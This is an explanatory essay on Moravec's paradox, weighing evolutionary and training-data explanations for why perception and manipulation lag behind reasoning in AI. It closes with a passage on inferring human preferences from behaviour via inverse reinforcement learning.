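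Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes for programming and two minutes for clicking through software, and β is 0.6, about METR's average. It has an 88% chance of finishing a ten-minute programming task, a 69% chance of finishing a 40-minute one, and only a 20% chance of finishing a ten-minute clicking task. Within programming, tasks that are harder for people are also harder for the model. But the model is more likely to finish 40 minutes of programming than ten minutes of clicking, and people remember comparisons of that kind.

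So contrasts like Moravec's can be real even when difficulty for people and for AI rises together within each field. The horizons are dated, and METR calls the figures for individual benchmarks noisy. The result also depends on how we measure difficulty for people. For example, on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it.

### Erdil's forecasts

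If the paradox were only an effect of which tasks get noticed, it should be useless for prediction, as Narayanan says it is. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (December 2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, used it to forecast which work AI would automate first. Erdil reasons from evolution to a rule of thumb that the bigger the performance gap between the typical person and the best people with equal training, the sooner AI will automate the task. By this rule, AI should automate at least part of the following work early: the abstract side of mathematics and scientific research, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and much of senior management. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons should be automated later.

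The forecast about mathematics came true within two years. Software engineering is a partial success, because AI can often finish programming tasks that take a skilled person a day but has not replaced the profession. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 essay in which Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it won't, and that the data still do not show AI causing mass unemployment. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives one reason why AI can finish such tasks without replacing the people who do the job. An eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire could do in eight hours than to what someone who knows the job could do.

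The forecast is harder to score for art and management, because Erdil set no threshold for partial automation. Erdil mostly expected managers to become more productive rather than be replaced. Robots that succeed at about half of a list of household chores pose little threat yet to the jobs of plumbers and mechanics. Driving is a problem for the forecast, though, because Erdil expected any job with high demands on perception and movement to be difficult to automate, and self-driving cars already carry passengers commercially.

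That is a fairly good record but weak evidence for the paradox. By December 2024 AI was already improving quickly at mathematics and programming, and someone who had never heard of Moravec could have made the same two forecasts by extending the trend. Schaal's index also agrees with Erdil's list, but this isn't independent evidence because Schaal built the index from Erdil's essay.

### Which claims survive

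The selection objection most weakens claim (a), that what is hard for people is generally easy for machines and vice versa. That claim covers all tasks, and nobody has a fair sample of them. The closest substitutes mostly show weak positive correlations between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines, and none comes close to −0.82. Even Erdil, who defends the paradox, writes only that the two are weakly correlated at best, and rejects the view that they are unrelated.

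Claim (b), that perception and movement are harder to build than reasoning, depends less on which tasks get noticed. It compares two kinds of skill, so adding tasks like noughts and crosses or predicting share prices to the sample doesn't affect it. But the choice of examples within each kind still matters. Narayanan points out that the early reasoning programs worked in closed domains like chess, where the rules are complete, and broke down where they needed common sense. Someone who compared driving with giving legal advice, instead of folding shirts with chess, might see no gap. The mathematics results of 2026 go well beyond chess, but they come from a field where a computer can check the answer. The evidence supports a narrower version of (b), that handling objects has been harder to build than formal reasoning.

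The objection does not weaken claim (c), that being able to do a thing does not mean being able to specify it. A few clear cases are enough to establish that, such as the specialists who left common sense out of their expert systems. People can play noughts and crosses easily and also write down how, but this is consistent with (c), which does not imply that every easy skill is hard to specify. How many easy skills are hard to specify is an open question, which a fair sample would help answer. The answer would not change the problem for a programmer who wants a machine to notice that a friend is annoyed.

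## How far does evolution explain it?

Moravec thought that handling objects was harder to build than formal reasoning because evolution had worked on it for far longer. His argument has four steps:

1. For hundreds of millions of years, animals needed to see and move well in order to survive.
2. Natural selection therefore organised large parts of the brain efficiently for seeing and moving.
3. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, which is too recent for selection to have done the same for it.
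4. People are therefore very good at seeing and moving and rather bad at reasoning, so a machine can match their reasoning with a much less refined design.

Moravec meant that people are bad at reasoning compared with what is possible. His example in *The Universal Robot* is William Shanks, who published 707 digits of pi in 1873 after several years of calculating by hand. Every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer worked out more than a billion digits in a few months. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but writing a program that plays much better than he does isn't especially difficult.

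### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec also estimated how much computing the old skills require. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. According to Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

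$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second.}$$

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives $10^{14}$ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was doing the equivalent of about $3 \times 10^{12}$ instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took this as support for the estimate. The support is weak because he had no separate evidence for that fraction.

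Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold twice. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the 1970s he put it at $10^{12}$ operations per second by comparing the brain with computer switches. For *Mind Children* he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got $10^{13}$. In 1998 he scaled by volume instead and got $10^{14}$.

Moravec's figure for the retina has held up worst. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, points out that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate movement and adapt to different lighting. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's output are 10,000 to 100,000 times higher than Moravec's, though Carlsmith is very unsure of them and thinks the networks may do far more computing than the job needs. For the whole brain,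 Carlsmith relied mainly on a different method, based on the signals that neurons send each other, and got a range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second, which includes Moravec's $10^{14}$.

Moravec's hardware forecast was also accurate. In 1988 he expected a computer costing 10,000 dollars to reach $10^{13}$ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. By 2020 a graphics chip at that price could do up to $10^{14}$. But cheap computing did not give robots the skills of a one-year-old, so if evolution gave people an advantage at perceiving and moving, that advantage must include more than raw computing power.

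### Why age is not enough

Erdil thinks the advantage comes from better algorithms, and that a skill's age alone does not determine how good its algorithms are. For example, animals have been communicating for a very long time, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil thinks selection for communication was weak until human culture began to develop rapidly, because an animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species communicates badly.

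Erdil therefore adds a second condition. The skill must be old, and being better at it must also have helped animals survive and reproduce. Perception and movement meet both conditions, while general reasoning is too recent to meet the first. The argument also works only if there was room for improvement. If evolution had found the best possible design for walking early on, the next hundred million years would not have improved it.

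The second condition makes sense, but communication is a doubtful example. A cable carries more data than a voice, but that is no more a sign of intelligence than a motorcycle's speed is. The hard part of communicating is often working out what the other person means, which data rates don't measure.

Moravec and Erdil also seem to disagree about social skills. In 1998 Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that AI was slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and social interaction on the high peaks alongside locomotion and hand-eye coordination. Erdil regards language as new in evolutionary terms, and so isn't surprised that fluent chatbots came before autonomous robots. Either account could apply to telling from a text message that a friend is annoyed, because this depends on language but may also use much older abilities for reading other people.

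### What the genome can hold

Moravec wrote that the brain's sensory and motor regions have "a billion years of experience" encoded in them. Evolution could pass that experience on only through the genome, which is far too small to list the brain's connections.

The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. At one byte each, recording their strengths would take 100 terabytes. Erdil gives the size of the human genome as 400 megabytes, but it has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes two bits because it has four possible values, for a total of about 750 megabytes. The synapse strengths would therefore take up 250,000 times as much space as the genome on Erdil's figure, or about 130,000 times on the larger one. Either way, the genome is far too small to record the strength of each synapse.

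In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador does the calculation differently, counting only the information needed to specify which neurons are connected. Picking out one neuron among $10^{11}$ takes $\log_2 10^{11}$, or about 37 bits, so specifying $10^{14}$ connections takes $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits. The genome can hold only about $6 \times 10^9$ bits, around 600,000 times fewer.

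In very small animals, the wiring information does fit in the genome. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, wired in much the same way in every worm of an inbred strain. By Zador's method, its wiring diagram would take about seven kilobytes. Moravec had already drawn this contrast in 1998, when he wrote that an insect's genome is large enough to specify its neurons' connections but compared the human brain to a block of marble that learning carves into shape.

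So evolution could set the human brain's general design, its rules for learning and some instincts, but it could not set the strength of each connection. Training an artificial neural network adjusts its connection strengths. Erdil concludes that evolution is more like a search for good ways to design and train a network than like the training itself.

Animals can still be born knowing a lot, because a short rule can produce a great deal of wiring. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and colts walk within hours of birth. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse reared by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents.

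Evolution often supplies a framework that learning fills in. Babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, but have to learn which face belongs to whom. Zador describes evolution across generations as an outer loop and learning within one life as an inner loop. Engineers who train a network from scratch have to reproduce the results of both.

### How much computing is a lifetime of learning?

If the connection strengths come from learning, one can estimate how much computing that learning involves. Erdil assumes that each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second and that each firing counts as roughly one operation. With $10^{14}$ synapses, the brain does $10^{14}$ to $10^{16}$ operations per second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so

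$$(10^{14} \text{ to } 10^{16}) \times 10^9 = 10^{23} \text{ to } 10^{25} \text{ operations.}$$

The firing rate is uncertain. Carlsmith thinks 0.1 to 1 firings per second is more plausible, which would make the total 10 to 100 times smaller.

The computation used to train large AI models has passed the top of Erdil's range. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 (2023) took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations and training Grok 4 (2025) took $5 \times 10^{26}$. Such models also learn from far more data than a person ever encounters. Erdil infers that the brain must still have better algorithms for some tasks, since otherwise AI would be ahead at everything.

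This conclusion is harder to draw about robots, because companies train their controllers with much less computing. Training Physical Intelligence's π0.5, the predecessor of the model in the robot olympics, took about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, less than the bottom of Erdil's range for a thirty-year-old. But Moravec compared machines with a one-year-old, whose brain has done between $3 \times 10^{21}$ and $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations by the same arithmetic, so the robot model and the baby have had roughly similar amounts of computing. Epoch AI does not think a lack of computing is holding robot models back, since the largest typically use about 1% of what leading models in other fields use.

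All these comparisons leave out evolution. If Zador is right about how much is innate, a baby starts with much of what it needs already in place, and the lifetime figure understates what it took to produce a brain that can learn to walk.

### Why old skills look easy

Moravec's argument explains why perception is hard to build, but it does not explain why people thought it was easy. In *The Universal Robot*, he suggests that nobody appreciated the skill because every human being and most animals share it. Erdil develops this into an argument about how much people differ from one another.

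People judge how hard a task is partly by how much better the best performers are than everyone else. Chess looks hard because a few people are vastly better at it than the rest, while picking up a cup looks easy because nearly everyone can do it. But long, strong selection on a trait is one of the things that make people alike in it. Erdil notes that nobody inherits a metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's, while genes could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. On this view, people mistake similar levels of ability for a sign that a skill is simple, when they are a sign of long, strong selection for it.

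A simple model shows how selection reduces differences between people. Suppose a gene variant makes its carriers slightly clumsy, and they have 1% fewer children than other people. If half the population has the variant at first, fewer than 1% will have it after 500 generations, or roughly 12,500 years. By the same arithmetic, 100,000 years would have been enough to remove many of the variants that make people worse at reasoning, if poor reasoners had also had fewer children. People still differ greatly at mathematics, which favours Erdil's emphasis on an ability's reproductive value over Moravec's emphasis on its age. However, real abilities depend on many genes with small effects, and evolving a new ability takes longer than removing faults from an old one.

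Variance between people is still a rough guide to how old a skill is. Writing is only a few thousand years old, but most adults can read a road sign about equally well because schools teach nearly everyone to read. People differ enormously in how well they play football, even though it relies on very old skills. Erdil treats variance as only one signal among many.

### Does reasoning depend on the older skills?

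In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan calls the evolutionary explanation highly dubious and complains that AI researchers have a history of making things up about the brain without any background in neuroscience or evolutionary biology. Zador, who has such a background, quotes Moravec's evolutionary passage with approval. But Narayanan also has an objection that doesn't depend on anyone's credentials.

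Step 4 treats reasoning as a skill that engineers can build separately. Moravec admitted that human reasoning works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. Narayanan suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without that support. If so, programs like Shakey's planner were misleading evidence that reasoning is easy.

AI's mathematical results in 2026 are evidence against the strong form of this objection. Models without bodies solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, while robots still had trouble with laundry. Zador had expected roughly the reverse, suggesting in 2019 that AI should first aim for the intelligence of a mouse, and that human intelligence might then be only a small step away. Evidently, at least some reasoning does not require a mouse's skill at moving around.

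Narayanan could reply that the models learned from text written by people with bodies, and so picked up some of the older knowledge indirectly. He also offers a non-biological explanation of AI's uneven reasoning. A computer can check a chess game or a proof immediately, but no program can write a million legal arguments and learn at once which were good. In medicine, AI is limited by what anyone knows. This explanation fits the success in mathematics at least as well as the evolutionary one does, and it also explains why that success need not carry over to law.

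### Evolution's designs and engineers' designs

An older objection is that a problem could be hard for evolution but easy for an engineer. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, raised it in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He wrote that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution", so the fact that animals use neural networks was no reason for engineers to use them. He added that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years on the lower levels of life, perhaps before sexual reproduction existed. If so, the total time is a poor measure of how much work went into eyes and limbs.

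Zador answers by comparing aeroplanes with birds. Planes fly faster, higher and further than birds, but they cannot dive into the water and catch a fish. Zador thinks people want machines to do the particular things that people do, and that this will require a design like the brain's. Computer vision gives this some support, since the networks that eventually succeeded were partly based on the structure of the visual cortex. But other designs might also have worked, and self-driving cars are useful without moving anything like an animal.

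### Was the explanation fitted afterwards?

Moravec's wording in 1991 gives reason to suspect that the evolutionary explanation was fitted to the result afterward. He wrote that "in hindsight" reasoning is easier than perceiving and acting, and that this was "not hard to rationalize in evolutionary terms". Evolutionary explanations are easy to invent. If robots had learned to fold shirts in 1970 and chess had remained unsolved, someone could have argued that seeing and moving must be simple because even insects do them.

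However, Moravec had already written about evolution in his thesis on the Stanford Cart, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980), where he argued that moving through the world encourages intelligence to evolve. Mammals, birds, and octopuses and squid all developed good eyes and large brains, and he thought their mobility was the reason. He described a film in which an octopus pulls the cork out of a fishbowl to get at a lobster. He was arguing that mobile robots were a promising route to intelligence, not predicting that reasoning would be easy to build. By then he also knew how badly robots had done with blocks.

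A fair test would rank skills by how strongly evolution had selected for them, without looking at what AI could do, and then compare that ranking with the order in which machines mastered them. Erdil's forecasts were closer to such a test than Moravec's argument was, but they came too late to be a fair one.

### An order without dates

The evolutionary argument helps predict which skills will be hardest for machines, but not when machines will acquire them. Moravec got his dates from the falling price of computing. In *The Universal Robot* he expected the robots of 2000 to 2010 to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he reported that the near-term predictions in *Mind Children* had held up well, except that household robots had not arrived. By early 2026, no general-purpose robot was known to have cooked even pasta. He did better with his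 1991 prediction that reasoning programs would be "quite superhuman" in forty years.

These missed dates count against Moravec's assumption that ability would keep pace with computing, but not against the order he predicted. That order could also be proved wrong, and computer vision is the hardest case for it to explain. Seeing is about as old as moving and at least as useful to an animal, so recognising objects should have been among the last skills computers mastered. Instead, as Narayanan points out, performance rose sharply around 2012 and 2013, when researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out.

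A defender of the evolutionary argument can reply that naming the object in a photograph is a small part of seeing. Carlsmith notes that networks with roughly human accuracy at sorting images into 1,000 categories could still fail on altered pictures that would not fool a person, and that the visual cortex does much more than classify images. The reply is fair, but it would be more convincing if someone had specified before 2012 which parts of vision were the hard ones. Erdil's version fits the evidence better because it allows that abundant training data can make up for worse algorithms. It also implies that a skill's evolutionary history is not enough to predict how soon a machine will learn it.

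## How far do training data and feedback explain it?

Training data could explain much of the pattern without reference to evolution. On this account, a machine learns a skill when people have recorded it in bulk, or when a computer can score the machine's attempts automatically. Programming has both advantages, because the internet holds a vast amount of code and a computer can run a program to see whether it works. Picking up a cup has neither, because everyone can do it without written instructions, and attempts happen in the physical world, where a computer can't automatically score them. Newman attributes much of the success of language models to ready-made data, in the form of the web and a substantial fraction of all the books ever written.

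### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large AI model. The largest set of robot data he knew of, which combined video with a record of each motor's position, came to about one year. He wrote that at that rate of collection, a general-purpose robot is 100,000 years away.

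The reading time is about right. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, reproduces a calculation by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then ran AI research at Meta. LeCun assumed $10^{13}$ tokens of text, three-quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

$$\frac{10^{13} \times 0.75}{250} = 3 \times 10^{10} \text{ minutes.}$$

That is about 57,000 years of reading without a break, or 170,000 years at eight hours a day.

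The forecast is much weaker, because it assumes that nobody will ever collect robot data faster. If 10,000 robots each recorded eight hours a day, they would produce about 3,300 years of data annually and reach Goldberg's total in 30 years. His company, Ambi Robotics, collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort packages. Goldberg uses the 100,000-year figure to argue for combining machine learning with conventional engineering, and doesn't expect anyone to wait that long.

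The size of the gap also depends on the unit. Goldberg measures both kinds of data in time, but an hour of video contains far more data than an hour of reading. On LeCun's assumptions, reading delivers about 11 bytes a second. If a robot's cameras record a megabyte a second, one year of robot data is roughly $3 \times 10^{13}$ bytes, about the same as 100,000 years of non-stop reading, so the gap disappears when both are measured in bytes.

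But much of that video might show the same towel on the same table. Xie and Alanwar (2026) found in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that a lack of variety in training can lead a robot to ignore instructions. In scenes where the layout had always gone with one task during training, a robot controller never carried out an instruction to do a different one. A controller of the same design succeeded 97% of the time in scenes where only the instruction identified the task. More recordings that always paired a layout with the same task would not have taught the first controller to follow instructions.

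### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun uses similar arithmetic to argue that text is the scarce resource. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he compared the $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes of text behind a language model with what a four-year-old has seen. He assumed 16,000 waking hours and two million nerve fibres from the eyes, each carrying 10 bytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (2 \times 10^6) \times 10 \approx 10^{15} \text{ bytes.}$$

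On these figures, the child had taken in about 50 times as much data as the model.

LeCun has since revised both sides of the comparison. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his newer estimate that the text on the internet and a four-year-old's visual experience each come to about $10^{14}$ bytes. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, he now puts the flow from the eyes at about one megabyte a second, down from 20. His estimates no longer show a fiftyfold difference, but he still concludes that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

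The lower rate is closer to the biological evidence. By scaling up from recordings of guinea pig cells, *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006) estimates that a human retina sends roughly $10^7$ bits a second. *The restless brain* estimates that only $10^4$ bits a second reach the input layer of the visual cortex. In the 2024 interview, though, LeCun described his $10^{15}$ bytes as the information reaching the visual cortex.

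| Estimate | Bytes per second | Total by age four | Compared with $10^{14}$ bytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun in 2024 | 20 million | $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ | 12 times as much |
| Retina, both eyes | 2.5 million | $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ | 1.4 times as much |
| LeCun's revised rate | 1 million | $5.8 \times 10^{13}$ | About half as much |
| Input to the visual cortex | 1,250 | $7.2 \times 10^{10}$ | About 1,400 times less |

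Bytes are a poor measure of what a child can learn, because one moment of vision looks much like the next. LeCun thinks this redundancy helps, since a machine can learn by predicting one part of a video from another. Measured in separate images instead of bytes, however, the machine has more data than the child. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) estimates that a five-year-old has seen between 10.6 and 85 million images, while one vision model learned from about 940 million.

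People born blind also pose a problem for LeCun's argument. They receive none of this visual data, yet Xie and Alanwar report that blind people's judgments of animals' shape, size and texture mostly agree with those of sighted people, and that they learn these things largely through language. Blind people do have touch, hearing and movement. The comparison with a four-year-old shows that text leaves out most of what the senses take in, but it doesn't show how much of that sensory data a mind needs.

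### Teleoperation, simulation and video

Roboticists have three main ways to make up for the missing recordings, and each loses something.

In **teleoperation**, a person repeatedly steers a robot by remote control through a task such as folding a towel, while a computer records the video and the motor positions. These recordings are the most useful data because they contain the movements the robot has to make. But they are slow to collect. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg points out that eight hours of work produces just eight hours of data. If the robot has no touch sensors, the recording also lacks what the operator would have felt doing the task by hand.

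In **simulation**, a robot practises inside a computer, so the amount of data is limited only by computing power. This works well for flying, walking and backflips, but badly for handling objects, because friction depends on tiny irregularities in a surface and objects bend slightly when something grips them. Even a simulation that looks perfect can be off by a fraction of a millimetre, which Goldberg notes can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

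**Human video** is plentiful, with about 35,000 years of it on YouTube, including a lot of cooking and laundry. But software cannot yet recover the exact three-dimensional movements of fingers from flat video, and video doesn't record force. Robotics and Automation News (2025) quotes Rodney Brooks's objection that "collecting just visual data is not collecting the right data", since human dexterity depends on dense touch sensors in the fingertips. The machines in the robot olympics managed without touch, which weakens the case that it is essential. But they had learned from recordings of robot movements, so their success doesn't show that video alone would have been enough.

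Robots already in use, such as Waymo's taxis and Ambi's package sorters, also collect data as they work, but only about jobs that robots can already do. In *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, Levine writes that most robot learning still depends on human demonstrations, though recent work lets robots improve from their own experience. To do that, a robot needs some way to detect which of its attempts succeeded.

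### What a computer can mark

A chess program can learn by playing millions of games against itself. The rules determine who won, and the program adjusts itself to make the winner's moves more likely in future. Each game supplies both new data and an exact score. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) describes language models learning in a similar way, by generating their own training data and keeping only what passes a verifier, a program that checks answers. (This is Shrikanth Narayanan, not the Arvind Narayanan who fact-checked the paradox.) For mathematics, the verifier can be a proof checker, which confirms that every line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones.

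A verifier can make a weak problem-solver strong. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of being right, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

With *p* at 1%, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts is correct is over 99%. The proof checker picks out the correct proof, and the model can then train on it and improve. If a model wrote 500 legal arguments and five were good, it would have no similar way to find those five. Courts give verdicts slowly, one case at a time, and a good argument can lose.

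Law is also an open domain in Arvind Narayanan's sense, meaning that it lacks complete rules like those of chess. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he cites IBM's Watson as a system that did very well in narrow demonstrations and failed in real settings. But programming suggests that automatic scoring matters more than complete rules. AI has become very good at writing programs, helped by tests that a computer can run, even though no rulebook lists what a customer might want from software.

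Shirt-folding shows that a score alone isn't enough either. A camera could judge fairly well whether a shirt is folded, but each attempt takes minutes and adds wear to the robot, and someone has to crumple the shirt before the next one.

Medical decisions sometimes lack even an agreed measure of success. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, describes an oncologist planning treatment for a 72-year-old with advanced lung cancer, whose family disagree about whether to treat it aggressively or focus on comfort. All the information fits on a screen, but Li argues that more data cannot settle such a case because the people involved disagree about what a good outcome would be. Li also thinks AI can never take over such decisions, partly because a particular person has to be responsible for them. This reason is about institutions and would apply however good the AI's judgment was.

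### Computer vision as a test case

Until about 2012, recognising objects was a standard example of the paradox. In the late 1980s, LeCun had built a convolutional network, the kind of neural network that would eventually do it, but researchers lacked a large set of labelled pictures and enough computing power to learn from them. ImageNet supplied over a million photographs, which people had sorted into 1,000 categories for an annual competition. Graphics chips designed for video games supplied the computing power. In the 2012 competition, a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton made five guesses per picture and missed the right label about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

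The evolutionary age of vision did not change in 2012, so it cannot explain the jump. Evolution may have made people good at seeing, but engineers got a machine to name what is in a photograph without repeating that process. The pictures and the chips arrived together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. To the extent that the chips mattered, the jump supports Moravec's view that machines needed more computing power.

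The breakthrough also covered only part of vision. According to Newman, the unsolved problems include picking an object out of a crowded scene, seeing where to grasp it, and judging where it is safe to step. The data explanation fits this well, because people caption photographs with what is in them, but hardly anyone marks where to grasp an object.

Brooks, by contrast, attributes the success of speech recognition, image labelling and language models partly to engineers who designed a first stage for each that put the raw signal into a form a network could learn from, Robotics and Automation News reports. If he is right, recording more touch data will not help much until someone works out how to represent touch.

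### Where the two explanations disagree

The skills in this table differ in their evolutionary age and in how easily machines can get data or feedback.

| Skill | Evolutionary age | Data and feedback | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Recent | Much text, automatic checking | Solves open problems |
| Conversation in writing | Recent | Much text | Fluent |
| Naming objects in photographs | Old | Many labelled pictures | Rapid since 2012 |
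| Walking | Old | Good simulations | Good on predictable ground |
| Handling objects | Old | Few recordings, poor simulations | Unreliable |
| Legal argument | Recent | Much text, no automatic score | Less secure than mathematics |

A skill's age and the available data and feedback both correctly predict how hard mathematics, conversation and handling objects are for AI, so these cases cannot show which explanation is better. Language is especially unhelpful because it is both recent and richly recorded. Photographs and walking favour data and feedback. If difficulty depended on a skill's age, walking should have been at least as hard as handling objects, because animals moved around long before any of them had hands. Simulation explains why walking came first, although walking also tolerates larger errors. Law also favours data and feedback, but nobody has measured AI's progress there as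 clearly as in mathematics.

These are six chosen examples, and someone could have fitted the data explanation to them afterwards, just as Moravec may have fitted the evolutionary one. The robot olympics experiment is better evidence. Its controller without broad training on robot data did far worse than the one with it, and nobody can do a comparable experiment on evolution.

The data explanation doesn't account for how little data people need. Frank (2023) estimates that a person is unlikely to have heard more than about 200 million words by the age of 20. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from 500 billion tokens. LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Zador would answer that animals have less to learn because evolution has given them much of their ability at birth.

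Researchers can test this by giving a network with few built-in assumptions the kind of experience a young animal gets:

- *Newborn animals.* *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) reports that standard vision networks learned to recognise features of objects even from surroundings containing a single object. It estimates that a newborn animal takes in 430,000 images on its first day, so its experience is less sparse than it seems.
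- *Children's video.* *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023) found strong visual abilities in general-purpose models that had learned from video of what children see. Scientific American describes a model that learned to match words to pictures from 61 hours of footage from a baby's camera.
- *Adult-level recognition.* *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (2021) trained models on 54 days of natural video and estimated that they would need a million to a billion years of it to match people on ImageNet.

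The last estimate extrapolates from under two months to at least a million years, so the exact figure means little. ImageNet also includes many categories that a small child could not name. Still, the results together suggest that a network can learn the beginnings of vision from ordinary experience, but people get much further on the same amount of experience. Evolution remains a good candidate for explaining that difference, though data and feedback are the better guide to which skills machines will learn next.

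Evolution may also be one reason the data are missing. If natural selection made nearly everyone good at picking up cups, nobody had a reason to write a manual on it. The skills most refined by natural selection would then tend to have the fewest written records, so both explanations would often predict that the same skills are hard for machines, even if only one of them explained why.

### What text records about wanting

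People constantly write about what they want in product reviews, complaints and letters to advice columns, and novels describe what characters secretly hope for. If the data explanation is right, AI should have a better chance of learning to infer preferences than of learning to do laundry.

But these are mostly preferences that someone had a reason to put into words. When the friend answered "Fine." to the third postponement, the useful evidence was her usual way of replying and the two earlier postponements. No public text contains that history, though someone could describe it to an AI. On the phone, her tone and perhaps a pause before she answered would also have helped. Xie and Alanwar cite a finding that speech in 17 languages conveys about 39 bits a second through its words. Tone and emotion convey more, most of which a transcript loses. Even some AI models that accept audio still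 answer questions about a speaker's voice from the transcript.

Guesses about what someone wants are also hard to score. A proof checker can reject a bad proof, but the friend might say she isn't annoyed when she is, and an apology she welcomes may still have been for the wrong thing. Developers can ask people which of two AI answers they prefer and collect many such choices, but someone still has to work out from those choices what people wanted.

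Li's cancer patient may never have said what quality of life means to them. The daughter who insists on aggressive treatment may be expressing the patient's wishes or her own grief. Li thinks that some of what the doctor needs to know forms only during the conversation with the family, in which case no earlier record could contain it. A camera in the room would record what people said and did during that conversation, but not what they wanted.

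## Can preferences be read off behaviour alone?

Even an observer who knew everything a person had done, and everything they would do or say in any other situation, could not tell what the person wanted without assuming something about how their wants lead to their actions. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and also show that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

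Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong, at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, studied inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Most IRL methods assume that people do whatever best gets them what they want, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as always underestimating how long a job will take. Mindermann and Armstrong asked what an observer could infer without knowing how rational the person is.

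### Planners and rewards

A planner is the process, including any biases and errors, that turns a reward function into a policy. If *p* is a person's planner and *R* is their reward function, then their policy π is *p*(*R*). An observer who knows π has to infer *p* and *R* from it, but any pair for which *p*(*R*) = π is compatible with what the person does.

To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Mindermann and Armstrong assume the observer knows the person's policy perfectly. Such an observer can already predict every action, so watching the person for longer would not help.

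Someone who always chooses tea over coffee may like tea and choose well. They may instead like coffee and choose as badly as possible, always taking the drink they like less. Or they may want nothing at all, and take the tea much as a stone rolls downhill. All three explanations predict the same choices. Asking the person doesn't settle it, because how they would answer is part of their behaviour too. Someone who likes coffee and always chooses badly would also say they love tea.

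### Any reward function fits any behaviour

The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* with *p*(*R*) = π. The proof uses the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Mindermann and Armstrong call this proof trivial.

Suppose the tea drinker prefers tea, prefers coffee or is indifferent. A planner specifies which drink each preference leads to, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners and 24 pairs of planner and preference. Seeing the person choose tea rules out 12 pairs. Of the 12 that remain, four include a preference for tea, four a preference for coffee and four indifference. The observer has therefore ruled out half of the explanations without learning anything about the person's preference.

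The observer can do better only by treating some planners as more likely than others. In terms of probability, the chance of seeing the policy π from someone with the reward function *R* is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p).$$

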